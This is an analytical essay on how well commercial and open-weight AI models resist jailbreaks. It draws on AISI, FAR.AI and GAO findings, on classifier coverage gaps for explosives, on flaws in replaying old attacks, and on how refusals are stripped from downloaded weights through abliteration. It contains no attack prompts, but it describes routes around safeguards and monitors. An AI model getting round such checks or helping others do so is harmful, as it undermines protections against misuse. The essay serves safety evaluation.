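*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is fair for Grok and Gemini, since two competing products had already blocked the same attacks. It is too optimistic about those two products, however, because AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

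### How long an expert needs

AISI measures robustness by the time its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was still exploitable. The second required a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

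The improvement depends heavily on the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, says jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such gaps to how much effort companies put into particular subjects, and adds that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without hurting ordinary customers. By that reasoning, conventional explosives are harder to block because information about them has more legitimate uses.

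A model's general ability only weakly predicted how well it resisted attacks. In a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A stronger model may even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

The most recent figure AISI has published for how long experts took to jailbreak a named commercial model is for GPT-5.5, in 2026. Its specialists took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* also reports about six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

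FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, including cyber. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference between this result and AISI's, and so may the testing methods. AISI's specialists could study the system and change their approach, while FAR.AI used attacks it had prepared in advance.

Six or seven hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user but a small one for an organised group, which can share a universal jailbreak once it has found one. AISI notes that this time measures how hard it is to make the model comply, not how useful its answers are.

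### Do the strongest classifiers cover explosives?

The public documents give little assurance that the strongest safeguards cover conventional explosives. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks risks from biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI assigns its strictest safeguards according to these categories, which do not include conventional explosives. Anthropic likewise aimed its classifiers at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it first put them into regular service in 2025, and has since added others for cybersecurity.

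Both companies forbid help with bombs, so refusal training and general moderation still apply. But AISI warns that an extra monitoring model may be designed for one kind of request, leaving answers to other kinds much easier to obtain. This could help explain how GAO's investigators got plans for a bombing from finished products whose makers had spent more than a year building classifiers. GAO did not publish enough detail to test that explanation.

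FAR.AI had more encouraging results. It found no universal jailbreak for explosives in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either, so some part of their protection extends beyond the categories in the system cards, though the test cannot show which part. The experts who reviewed FAR.AI's requests agreed less often about explosives and chemistry than about the other subjects, because the same procedures and materials have educational and industrial uses.

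### Replaying old attacks

After an attack becomes known, a company often reruns the same prompts on its next model, as OpenAI did with the prompts from GAO's test. The result can exaggerate the improvement.

Chance accounts for some of the apparent improvement. Most successful prompts failed when Hughes and colleagues sent them to the same model again, so replaying a collection of them would make even an unchanged model look much safer. A company can control for this by also replaying the prompts several times on the old model.

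The other problem is that developers patch particular prompts. Timm and colleagues expected the exact wording of published techniques to fail but thought the underlying ideas might still work, so they adapted the techniques instead of copying them. Rewording tests by Shen and colleagues support that expectation. A fair test therefore gives attackers the same time and budget against both versions and lets them adapt to each.

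Some companies now do part of this testing themselves. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI also planned to continue the search after release, which checks a changing product better than a fixed list of prompts does.

### Models that anyone can download

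Most of the added safeguards work only if the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any input or output classifier that comes with it, because the classifier is a separate program. That person also has no account for the developer to suspend, and the developer cannot repair a copy that is already on someone else's computer.

Training is the only safeguard left in an open-weight model, and it is easy to undo. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. People publicly share "abliterated" models, often made by suppressing a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found. All 13 that Tech against Terrorism tested failed, and the group's researchers say the safety measures on leading models can be stripped within three days. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise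 than closed ones.

Recovery training and reasoning steps do not solve this problem, because someone with the weights can train them away too. Filtering the pretraining data is more promising, but AISI says the evidence for it is early and that it is unclear how precisely filtering can target harmful knowledge.

Strong safeguards on the leading commercial products can still give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheaply and widely available. AISI calls the period between the capability's first appearance and that point an "adaptation buffer". Its length depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up, and the cost of building a model with a given level of ability has historically fallen fast.
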